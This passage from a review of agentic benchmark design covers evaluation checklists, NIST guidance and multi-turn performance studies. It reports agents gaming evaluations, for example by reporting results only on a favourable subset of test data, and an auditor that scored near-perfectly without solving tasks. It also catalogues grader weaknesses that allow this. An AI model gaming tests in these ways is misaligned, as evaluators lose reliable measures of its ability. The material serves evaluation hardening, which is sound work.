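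The case shows that this kind of review can find large errors in a complicated benchmark. It is weaker evidence for the checklist itself, because no second team reviewed CVE-Bench without it. The reviewers also had an unusual advantage, because the checklist's lead authors had also built CVE-Bench. Even they had trouble matching the faults to checklist items. They list the faulty log check under the requirement to include every successful end state. That requirement seems meant to stop graders from rejecting correct work, but this grader accepted failed work.

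### A checklist that treats the agent as an adversary

Most of Zhu and colleagues' items guard against honest mistakes by designers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, start from the assumption that an agent may try to raise its score by any available means. They reviewed reported cases of this behaviour, grouped the underlying flaws into eight classes, and turned these into the Agent-Eval Checklist. It has 30 questions in seven categories:

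- Isolation (6 questions): the evaluation code runs outside the agent's environment, and the agent cannot read the answers or alter the tests.
- Input handling (4): the grader treats everything the agent submits as data and never runs it as part of its own code.
- Judge robustness (5): a model acting as judge can tell the agent's work apart from its own instructions.
- Scoring robustness (5): text comparisons hold up against answers written to fool them, and crashed tasks still count in the total.
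- Evaluation logic (3): every task goes through the full grading process, and an agent that submits nothing scores zero on every task.
- Permissions (5): the agent has only the access that its task requires.
- Adversarial testing (2): reviewers examine the scoring code and attack the whole process before release.

Zhu and colleagues cover much of this in two items, one on access to the answers and one on exploitable weaknesses. Wang and colleagues break these into questions that a programmer can settle by reading the code. Zhu and colleagues say that a designer should report the idle agent's score, but Wang and colleagues go further and treat any task that it passes as flawed. A task in which the agent should refuse a request would therefore need some positive evidence of the refusal, such as a message that gives the correct reason.

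Wang and colleagues built an automated auditor based on their classes of flaws, and it got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. An agent could therefore do the same, but this does not mean that published scores on those benchmarks are false.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Automating ML for Science* that separating the agent from the evaluation helps prevent gaming. They asked agents to improve scientific machine-learning models. In a pilot that used the original researchers' code and data as released, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of the 12 tasks, for example by reporting results only for a favourable part of the test data. For the main study, they repaired the data splits, hid the test data and had a separate agent score the submitted models. Auditing agents then found no gaming in any run across the 25 tasks. The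 same auditors had caught every known case from the pilot, so they probably didn't overlook gaming in the main study. But the two studies used different tasks and differed in several other ways, so comparing them can't show which change made the difference.

Wang and colleagues' checklist deals almost entirely with scores that are too high. It has no question about impossible tasks, wrong reference answers or services that fail during a run, so a designer who uses it still needs the older checklist. Some of its advice could make underestimation worse. It recommends exact or near-exact matching for short answers, the kind of rule that made CORE-Bench's grader reject a correctly rounded number. Counting crashed tasks as failures is fair only if the agent, not the benchmark, caused the crash.

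Neither list has an item on simulated users. A designer could satisfy every applicable item with a simulated customer who forgets instructions, contradicts them or reveals them all in the first message. Some existing items could be extended to cover simulated users. The requirement that each task be solvable should mean that the agent can get every necessary detail by asking reasonable questions. The user's hidden instructions are close to an answer key, so the rule on isolation should cover what the user may reveal and when. Neither list requires designers to compare simulated users with real ones, or to consider whether putting every detail in the opening message makes the task easier than the job it represents. A single-turn benchmark could therefore satisfy both lists and still overstate how well an agent would work with people.

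### Official guidance

Government bodies have also begun to publish guidance. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models (AI 800-2) and invited comments until March 31, 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study agent reliability described their findings as directly relevant to the draft.

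A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty, which nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined did not report. NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which are statistical models that can separate differences between AI models from differences in the difficulty of individual questions. They often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current methods. NIST demonstrates them on 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks. The method should also suit agentic benchmarks, which often have few tasks of very uneven difficulty, but designers would have to adapt it to repeated runs and to differences between scaffolds.

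NIST (2026) published a further draft, AI 200-2, in August and asked for comments from researchers, business users and procurement specialists. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, including those of agents. The method starts from what the organisation needs to know. An airline could use it to test an agent on the airline's own policies and customer requests, whereas a checklist can only help the airline judge whether someone else's benchmark works as intended.

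NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that evaluate AI, excludes agentic evaluations from its best-practice document, although it notes that many of the same practices apply to them. It lists the agent's reliability, the design of the scaffold and the configuration of the sandbox as additional concerns, and refers readers to other sources, including NIST's AI 800-2 and a protocol by METR. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers the sandbox in detail but has gaps on reliability and scaffolds. It does not require repeated runs of the same agent, and its only item about scaffolds is the one on stating what the benchmark evaluates.

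Staff at the UK AI Security Institute helped to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and the institute maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. Some of its researchers also took part in a study of how to check checklist items against records of actual runs, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026).

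### Unequal faults, equal points

A checklist that gives one point per item can produce misleading totals. Zhu, Jin and colleagues' website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ranks benchmarks by their average percentage across the three parts of the checklist. SWE-Lancer gets 61.3 out of 100, slightly more than SWE-bench Verified, even though an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without doing any of the work.

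Because of the weights, SWE-Lancer loses more points for lacking an objective measure of test quality than for the fault that allows the perfect score. That fault makes it fail two of the ten task items, which lowers its overall result by 6.7 points. Lacking the measure lowers the result by 8.3 points, because only four outcome items apply to SWE-Lancer and each counts for more.

Wang and colleagues found that flaws varied widely in severity. Most of the flaws in their audit affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Many of the single-task flaws barely changed the score, while one benchmark-wide flaw could ruin the score.

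The checklist paper also reports experiments that estimate how far particular faults distorted scores, so it does not rely on totals alone. Mohl and colleagues go further and replace the yes-or-no mark with a scale from 0 to 3. A clear violation that does not seem to affect the results gets a 2, and only one that changes whether tasks pass or fail gets a 3. It would also be sensible to make a few items mandatory, because if an agent can read the answers or rewrite the tests, the score is unreliable however many other items the benchmark meets.

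### Who does the checking

Designers often assess their own benchmarks against the checklists. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking tasks, states that it satisfies every relevant item of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and gives reasons. The automatic grader agreed with human graders more consistently than a second human did, and scores varied little between repeated runs. The developers have also kept many tasks private to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

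The argument about trivial agents is less convincing. The developers treat the matter as settled because an agent that does nothing produces no files and so scores zero. A more demanding test would be to submit blank files, or a standard template with no analysis, and see how many points they earn.

Outside reviewers also make mistakes. In their main text, Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using a model as judge without validating it, but in their item-by-item report they give WebArena the point for validation, citing a test of the judge's accuracy. They found no exploitable weaknesses in SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld, and ranked MLE-bench first, with a score of 94.1. Wang and colleagues' auditor later found serious weaknesses in all three, so a point on this item means only that a particular reviewer found none at the time.

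Some items also require judgement. Mohl and colleagues had five people read traces for signs of four kinds of fault, and the readers often reasonably disagreed about whether an example counted. In one case, an agent used a secret key that it had apparently memorised from its training data. Neither the human grader nor the automatic scanners could determine whether this was a leaked answer or fair use of public knowledge.

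Traces can still make some of the claims testable. Mohl and colleagues ruled out eight of the checklist's 30 items on tasks and graders as unsuitable for this method. Tool versions, for example, are easier to check in the instructions, and comparing final states usually requires data that the trace does not contain. Of the remaining 22 items, they judged eleven especially suitable.

For the suitable items, a simple calculation shows how many traces a reviewer should read. Suppose a fault appears in 5% of runs and a careful reader notices it 80% of the time. Each trace then has a 4% chance of revealing the fault, and the chance of reading 75 traces without noticing it is

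0.96^75 ≈ 5%

A reviewer who finds nothing in about 75 traces can therefore be fairly confident that the fault affects fewer than 5% of runs with that agent. An automatic scanner that catches half of the cases needs about 120 traces. Reporting such a sample would give readers much more information than a ticked checklist box. However, the result does not carry over to more capable agents.

### Stability and openness

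The requirement that environments not change creates a problem that the checklist doesn't resolve. Real websites change all the time, and an agent that does well on a frozen copy may fail when a button moves. On their website, Zhu and colleagues recommend frozen sites only where possible, so they seem to accept that some benchmarks will need live ones.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by distinguishing between the agent's environment and the grader. In OSWorld, changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points, partly because the grader relied on the old layouts. A grader that does not depend on a site's layout could still work after many such changes. Designers can also freeze several versions of a site and test agents on all of them, which would make the scores reproducible and show whether an agent can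 cope with an unfamiliar layout. Frozen copies can't represent changes that nobody anticipated, so a benchmark for agents that will use the open web probably needs a small live section, scored separately.

Outsiders can audit a benchmark much more easily if they can read its tasks and code, and nearly all of the faults described here were found in public benchmarks. But public tasks also end up in training data, and published grading code may help a model learn what the grader rewards. All ten benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' sample published at least some of their tasks, but only three got credit for measures against contamination.

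A private test set is the usual compromise. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes an official version, in which NIST runs models on data their developers have not seen. The programme starts with image analysis and does not yet cover agents. Agentic benchmarks are harder to keep secret because the agent has to read the task and work in the environment, and a company that runs its model on its own computers can keep a record of what the agent read and did.

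Keeping tasks private also hides their faults. If τ-bench's airline tasks had been secret, users might never have discovered the problems in so many of them. A reasonable arrangement is to publish the harness and a substantial sample of tasks, keep the rest private, and let independent reviewers inspect the private tasks under a nondisclosure agreement. If both sets were created the same way and are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public tasks has probably seen them, or something very similar, in training.

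## Controlled experiments: the same question in one message or several

In May 2025, Laban and Hayashi took tasks from existing single-turn benchmarks and gave them to models in two forms, complete in one message or spread over several. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Both forms use the same task and grader, so a difference in scores can't come from one set of tasks being harder. Later researchers have mostly reused their method or tasks. These tasks ask for a short output, such as a function or a database query, with no environment to explore, so the experiments test the language model inside an agent more than the whole agent.

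### How the experiment works

One of the original instructions is a school maths problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can build 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. (Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.) The split version has five pieces:

- the question, which asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready
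- the fact that he is preparing to fight his sister
- his rate of 20 snowballs an hour
- his target of 60
- the rate at which they melt

The first piece always states the goal. The others can come in any order, and together the pieces must contain everything in the original instruction. Laban and Hayashi used GPT-4o to draft the splits. They discarded an instruction if a model given all its pieces at once scored less than 80% of the original score, and they checked and edited the rest by hand.

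In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the instruction and reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever fits best and rephrasing it. Nobody tells the model under test that more details will follow. Whenever the model offers a complete answer, the software extracts and grades it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the user has nothing left to reveal. The model may therefore get several attempts in a conversation but only one when the instruction arrives whole, which gives the conversation an advantage. In a manual check of 200 conversations, errors by the simulated user or the grading software disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%.

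The experiment used 600 instructions from six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents. Fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times in each of three conditions. They received either the full instruction, the instruction split into pieces and listed in one message, or the same pieces one at a time in separate messages.

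The list is the control that makes the experiment convincing, because it tests whether splitting the instruction lost or garbled information. If it had, models would have done badly on the list too, but their scores averaged 95.1% of those on the full instruction. Three of the smallest models were more sensitive to the rewording and kept only 86% to 92%. The earlier filtering guaranteed part of this result by removing the worst splits, as intended. The main remaining difference between the list and the conversation is that the conversation gives the information gradually.

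### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time, with an average relative drop of 39%. To get this figure, Laban and Hayashi divided each model's score in conversation by its score on the full instruction for each task, then averaged the ratios.

The 39% drop summarizes the experiment better than the milder comparison in the paper's introduction, from 90% to 65%, which is a drop of 25 percentage points, or 28%. The method of averaging does not explain the difference, since a plain average of all the scores in the results table falls from about 67% to 40%, which is 27 points, or again about 40%. The loss in points is similar, but it starts from a much lower score. A score of 90% is typical only of the stronger models on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. In conversation, even the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged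 only 63% on those tasks.

Laban and Hayashi also asked whether the models had become worse or merely less consistent. If N runs of one instruction earn scores S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100, then

- average performance = (S₁ + … + S_N)/N
- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is a model's score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its scores on good and bad runs. Suppose a model averages 60% on ten instructions. It might solve six of them every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them on about two runs in three, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. The results looked more like the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points between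 good and bad runs of the same instruction.

These measures are coarse when a model can only pass or fail. Over ten runs, an instruction the model solves twice and one it solves eight times both get an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A drop from near-certain success to succeeding only some of the time will therefore show up mostly as unreliability. The finding shows that the models could usually still solve the problem on some runs, but not why they failed on the others.

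One printed conversation shows a typical failure. The user wanted a total calorie count for some pastries and gave the details over several messages. Llama 3.1 8B invented four pastries in its first reply, then kept revising its figures for them as the user supplied the real details. Its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone rather than the total.

The evidence that models do worse when they answer too soon comes from the coding and maths conversations. Models scored an average of 30.9 when they first proposed a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and problems that invite an early guess may differ in other ways. Even the successful programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction, which suggests that they still contained parts of earlier guesses. Models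 also neglected the middle of the conversation. When they received documents to summarise over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the final summary were to documents from the last turn, and about 8% each were to documents from the second and third. Scores fell about as much for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason before answering, as for the other models.

Translation was the one exception. When Laban and Hayashi gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document two sentences at a time, asking each time for a translation of everything so far, the models did no worse than when they got the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what came before, whereas the melting rate changes Jay's whole answer.

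### Repeating the details and reducing randomness

If models merely forget earlier details, reminding them should help. Laban and Hayashi tried two kinds of reminder on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Pieces one at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| The same, with every message repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |
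| Pieces one at a time, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Repetition in every message recovered nearly a third of the loss for the smaller model and less than a fifth for the larger one. The final recap recovered more, but it isn't practical because software can't predict which of a real user's messages will be the last.

The recap is more useful as evidence about the cause. Its final message contains the same details as the list in the second row, but the scores are 14 to 18 points lower. The obvious remaining difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's answers.

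Another possible remedy is to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of zero, unreliability on full instructions fell from 16.0 to 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini and from 17.8 to 2.8 for GPT-4o. In conversation it stayed at about 30 for both, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Tiny numerical differences in the hardware can still change a word, and one changed word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

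### Results for newer models

All 15 models are old by late-2026 standards. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) tested two of them again, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that when the pieces came over several messages, the models kept about 60% of the score they got when the pieces came as a list in one message. Two studies from 2026 provide more recent evidence and separate the effect of late details from the effects of other things that happen in conversations.

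In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 of the right-or-wrong tasks and graded only the last reply. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, so the answer is $300. After the user mentions the four bags, the conversation can continue as usual, pause for two questions that change nothing, or include a proposal to make it two bags, which the user then accepts or rejects.

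| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7% |
| Pieces one at a time | 55.4% |
| The same, with two neutral questions | 51.0% |
| The same, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| The same, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Splitting the task across several messages lowered the average score by 36.3 percentage points, and adding harmless discussion lowered it by another 4.4. Rejecting a proposal lowered scores more than accepting one, even though a rejection leaves the task unchanged. Across ten models, 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content. For instance, GPT-5.6 Luna calculated a worker's earnings at $0.90 a task after the user had rejected that figure and kept $0.80. Some of these errors also occur within a single message, so a single-turn benchmark could test for them. When Chen and colleagues put the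 whole task, the proposal and the rejection into one message, the average score was 84.2%.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives scores for each task in one message, then for the same task split across several messages.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% → 93% | 98% → 95% | 45% → 25% |
| Maths | 95% → 77% | 98% → 56% | 76% → 34% |
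| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 93% → 36% | 79% → 22% |
| Tool calls | 87% → 41% | 94% → 38% | 93% → 56% |

In code, the two recent models score almost as well when the question is split across several messages as when it comes in one, perhaps because their developers trained them on long programming conversations. Another new model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was less consistent. It scored 99% on code with or without splitting, but only 44% when the user decided to rename the function halfway through.

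The other rows need some caution. On split tool-call tasks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beat all seven other models. Laban and Hayashi's results contain a similar reversal, with Llama 3.3 70B at 71% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 36%. Grading may be part of the explanation. These tasks require several calls, such as one for the area of each of three gardens. A sensible agent might make each call as soon as it has the measurements, then fail because its last reply contains only the last call. Grading all the calls in a conversation together would test this. The database results are also odd, because five models of quite different ability scored between 42% and 43%. Something in the tasks or the simulated conversations may be limiting the scores, in which case the 36-point average overstates what the models lost.

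In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) made the original problem the final state of a conversation, so that the original grader still applied, and invented an earlier history. The user can reveal a detail late, revise one (New York becomes Brooklyn), or switch from a related task (finding a restaurant becomes booking it). With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's scores were as follows:

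| Condition | Maths | Database queries | Web-style search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Details revealed late | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% |

The database and search columns are based on 100 questions each, so differences of a few points may be chance. In maths, late details alone now lower GPT-5.5's score by only three points, and most of the drop came from switching tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, three other models fell to zero with all three kinds of change. Tack and colleagues link this to the models running out of allowed tool calls, so those zeros partly reflect a limit in the harness.

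Chen's and Tack's groups found different losses from plain disclosure. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points on maths in Chen's experiment, while GPT-5.5 lost three in Tack's. Apart from the difference in models, the most likely reason is the simulated user. Tack and colleagues introduced only two late details and marked them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which made it explicit that the model had been missing information. Chen and colleagues simulated a terse, hurried user who gave one fragment at a time.

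### Retrieval systems and ordinary chat

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions across several messages. Each question requires several facts, such as who married a man who starred in the television series *Marcus Welby, M.D.* They tested ten models with seven search methods in 1.5 million conversations, and scored answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. When each search used all the user's messages so far, splitting the questions lowered the average score by 5.1 points, or 11.7%. When each search used only the latest message, splitting lowered it by 7.1 points.

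Comparing the three conditions shows that most of that loss came from rewording the question as a list of pieces. Without the list as a control, the experimenters would have blamed the conversation. Averaged over the search methods that used all the messages, the rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and delivering the pieces one at a time gained back about 0.6. BM25, which matches keywords, lost 11.7 points from the rewording and recovered 5.2 over the conversation, because repeated searches found some of the passages that the single search had missed. HippoRAG, which first extracts names from the question, lost only 1.4 points from the rewording but a further 3.4 from the conversation.

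Conversation still hurt performance in some respects. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. When a conversation and its matching single question had both found every supporting passage, the conversation scored 11.6 points lower on average. When each search used only the latest message, a final recap recovered at least 92% of the gap for the three methods that start by picking out names or keywords, and 7% to 39% for the others. A large drop is not inevitable, since Gemma 4 31B lost less than one point on average across the search methods.

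The gap is usually small when no information is missing. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on self-contained requests, sent either alone or after up to seven earlier exchanges on the same subject. A judge model compared each reply with a fixed reference reply. GPT-5 Chat beat the reference 88.5% of the time without the earlier exchanges and 83.5% with them. GPT-5.2's win rate changed by about one point, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with the earlier exchanges.

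Graf and colleagues had the judge compare each of ten models' replies in conversation with the same model's single-turn replies. The judge preferred GPT-5 Chat's reply in conversation only 40.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference, and only Qwen 3 8B scored above 50%. Earlier conversation therefore seems to lower quality a little even when the user leaves nothing out, but the large losses occur when models have to combine or discard what the user said earlier.

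### The dispute over the cause

Laban and Hayashi attribute the drop mainly to unreliability, and call on developers to train models that behave consistently over many turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are still able to do the tasks but misread what the user wants. They write the chance of a response R, given the conversation C, as a sum over the user's possible intentions I:

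P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

P(R | I) is the model's ability to carry out a known intention, and P(I | C) is the probability it assigns to that intention after reading the conversation. This decomposition resembles the earlier product u × s, but it also allows for a misreading that produces the right answer by luck. Liu and colleagues hold that the model's ability to carry out the task stays about the same, but it fails to infer the intention. Training rewards models for being helpful, so they fill gaps with what an average user would probably mean. The simulated user then compounds the error by moving on to the next detail without objecting to a wrong answer, and the model treats the lack of objection as approval.

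One remedy is a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which is all the model under test sees. GPT-5.2's score on the four right-or-wrong tasks fell from about 91% to 48.5% when the request was split into pieces in a natural order, and the mediator raised it to 72.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2's and GPT-4o-mini's scores also rose by more than 20 points each with the mediator. Forgetting explains little of the loss, since a memory system that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

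Liu and colleagues also claim that larger or better-trained models cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. That is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has normally supplied everything, and models do well when the same details arrive as a list. Liu and colleagues also base the claim on a loss of roughly 60% across models, whereas in Laban and Hayashi's results the models kept about 60% of their performance. GPT-5.6 Luna's steady performance on code is further evidence that better training can help.

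A third explanation fits more of the evidence. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) attributes the drop to early errors that remain in the assistant's messages and bias later replies. Deleting all those messages works surprisingly well, although it helps less when the user's next message depends on them, such as a request to shorten the previous draft. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also questions whether models should always be shown their past replies, and describes a classifier trained to decide when to leave them out.

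This explanation accounts for why restating the full task in a recap did not undo the effect of the preceding conversation. It may also account for much of the success of the mediator, which keeps the old answers from the model and learned a rule to ignore the assistant's replies. Tack and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.5 did not fully recover on database queries when the user's current wishes were restated at every turn. Its score after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached on a single message.

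The accounts conflict less than the papers suggest. Unreliability describes the pattern of results, and a model that guesses at missing details will guess differently from one run to the next. Mismatch explains why some guesses are wrong, and the stored replies explain why the wrong guesses persist. The mediator made scores higher and more consistent, as we would expect if much of the variation came from different guesses.

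The dispute matters for benchmark design because several of the remedies change the scaffold. A benchmark that gives the raw conversation to a model without a scaffold may underestimate a product whose scaffold rewrites requests or removes outdated replies.

### Whether artificial splitting exaggerates the effect

Few people would ask how long Jay needs and then mention his sister, his speed, his target and the melting in four separate messages. Laban and Hayashi concede that such small pieces can look unrealistic and adversarial. To test whether the size of the pieces mattered, they regrouped 31 instructions into versions with two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were much less reliable with two pieces than with the whole instruction in one message, and splitting further made little difference. This is good evidence that the drop in reliability does not depend on very small pieces,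 though the test covered only two models, both now old.

They also argue that their simulation is idealised and so probably understates the problem. The simulated user always states the goal at the start, never goes off topic or gives up, and has supplied every detail by the end. In a study that Laban and Hayashi cite, real people who tried to convey complete instructions through a chat window got all the details across only 34% of the time.

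That reply overlooks how unhelpful the simulated user can be. A person who sees four invented pastries will often object at once, which would tell the model to discard them. The simulated user can only supply the remaining pieces of the question. In the work of Tack and colleagues, where the user at least signals that a detail was forgotten, disclosing it late lowered GPT-5.1's score by one point in maths and did not lower it on database queries. The simulated user is therefore probably less helpful than an attentive person but more helpful than a confused one. Studies with human participants are needed to establish how closely any simulated user resembles real people.

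Because the loss depends so much on the simulated user, subtracting 39% from a single-turn score is not a reliable way to predict how a model will do in practice. A designer who wants a better estimate could keep the pieces fixed and vary the simulated user, with one version that stays silent about mistakes, one that objects to them, and one that says when more details are coming.

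## Controlled experiments: coding agents with a full specification or a user

Most experiments with split questions tested language models that had no environment to explore. A coding agent can read the repository and run tests, so it might be able to work out details that a user left out. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving five agents the same 75 programming tasks, once with complete instructions and once with a simulated developer who revealed the requirements gradually. The strongest agents scored about half as high with the simulated developer. Other benchmarks from 2026 show that the size and even the direction of the change depend on the simulated user.

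### The same 75 tasks with and without a user

The tasks come in equal numbers from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas, three recent single-turn benchmarks of difficult programming work. Raghavendra and colleagues picked tasks with many layered requirements and kept the original environments and graders. The original instructions specify everything the agent needs, including the names of functions that the tests call.

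In the interactive version, a language model plays a busy senior developer who knows the full instructions but not the tests. The developer starts with a short request and approves almost any reasonable plan. Once the agent has written some code, the developer searches the agent's files and raises one problem or new requirement at a time until satisfied. The agent can message the developer but cannot read the developer's instructions.

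| Model | Full instructions | With a user | Change in points | Steps per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | −24.0 | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | −23.3 | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | −12.0 | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 | 86 → 144 | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | −2.5 | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |

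Raghavendra and colleagues averaged two runs for the scores with a user, but ran the single-turn version only once because of its cost. Their 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8 with a user is 20.2% to 34.3%. The same method gives roughly 40% to 62% for its single-turn score, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6's drop of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 4.6 by 29 points with full instructions but by only 8 with a simulated user. The single-turn tasks may exaggerate how much more useful the stronger model is to a developer. However, a faulty user simulator could also shrink the gap. If it sometimes omits a necessary detail, then, like a grader that rejects correct work, it lowers a strong agent's score more than a weak one's.

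### What the drop contains

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs of the interactive version, allowing more than one label per run. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs in work that the agent had understood. Another third were for requirements that the developer had stated but the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14% of the labels.

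About another 12% were for requirements that the simulated developer never mentioned. In one task, the developer asked for a function that checks a web address against a list of allowed hosts. The tests also called the function without a list, so it needed a built-in default, which the developer had not mentioned. The agent's function required a list, so it failed. Such failures are normally the benchmark's fault, but some may be the agent's, because Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the developer could say more.

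Raghavendra and colleagues labeled only the failures in conversation, so their labels do not explain why agents did worse there than with full instructions. Even the best agents failed about half of the tasks with full instructions. Many of the technical bugs might therefore have occurred without a user.

Another analysis suggests that the better agents usually learned most of what the developer wanted. The researchers turned each task's instructions into a checklist of goals and had Sonnet 4.6 check the agents' work against it after every revision. By the end, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average. But an agent that addresses more than 90% of 12 goals can still miss one, which may be enough to fail the tests.

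The researchers also tried a neutral simulated user, which had no instructions to be terse or hold back details. The next table compares it with the original developer. Opus 4.7 simulated both users, so the last column differs slightly from the averages above.

| Model | Full instructions | Neutral user | Terse, exacting developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
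| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For four of the five models, most of the drop occurred even with the neutral user. This is surprising because, in the example Raghavendra and colleagues print, the neutral user gives a long specification in its first message. The drop may occur because the simulator's version of the instructions omits exact details that the tests depend on.

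A researcher could test that explanation with Laban and Hayashi's list condition, by collecting everything the simulated user said in a conversation and giving it to a fresh agent in one message. If the fresh agent also scored badly, the simulator would have lost information, but if it scored well, the conversation itself would have caused the original low score. SWE-INTERACT has no such control, so its 24-point drop is the combined effect of lost information and the conversation itself.

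### Turn budgets and rankings

SWE-INTERACT grades only the final code. UserSWE, whose developer may complain that "the export looks off", runs its tests after every turn, so its results can show how scores depend on the number of turns allowed. Wu and colleagues tested 11 agents on 72 tasks, of which 50 concern one issue and allow five turns, and 22 concern two linked issues and allow eight.

On each task, every agent works with a developer who has the same preset facts and changes of manner but responds to what that agent has done. The table shows the share of tasks that four leading agents had solved within a given number of turns.

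| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns | Length-discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |

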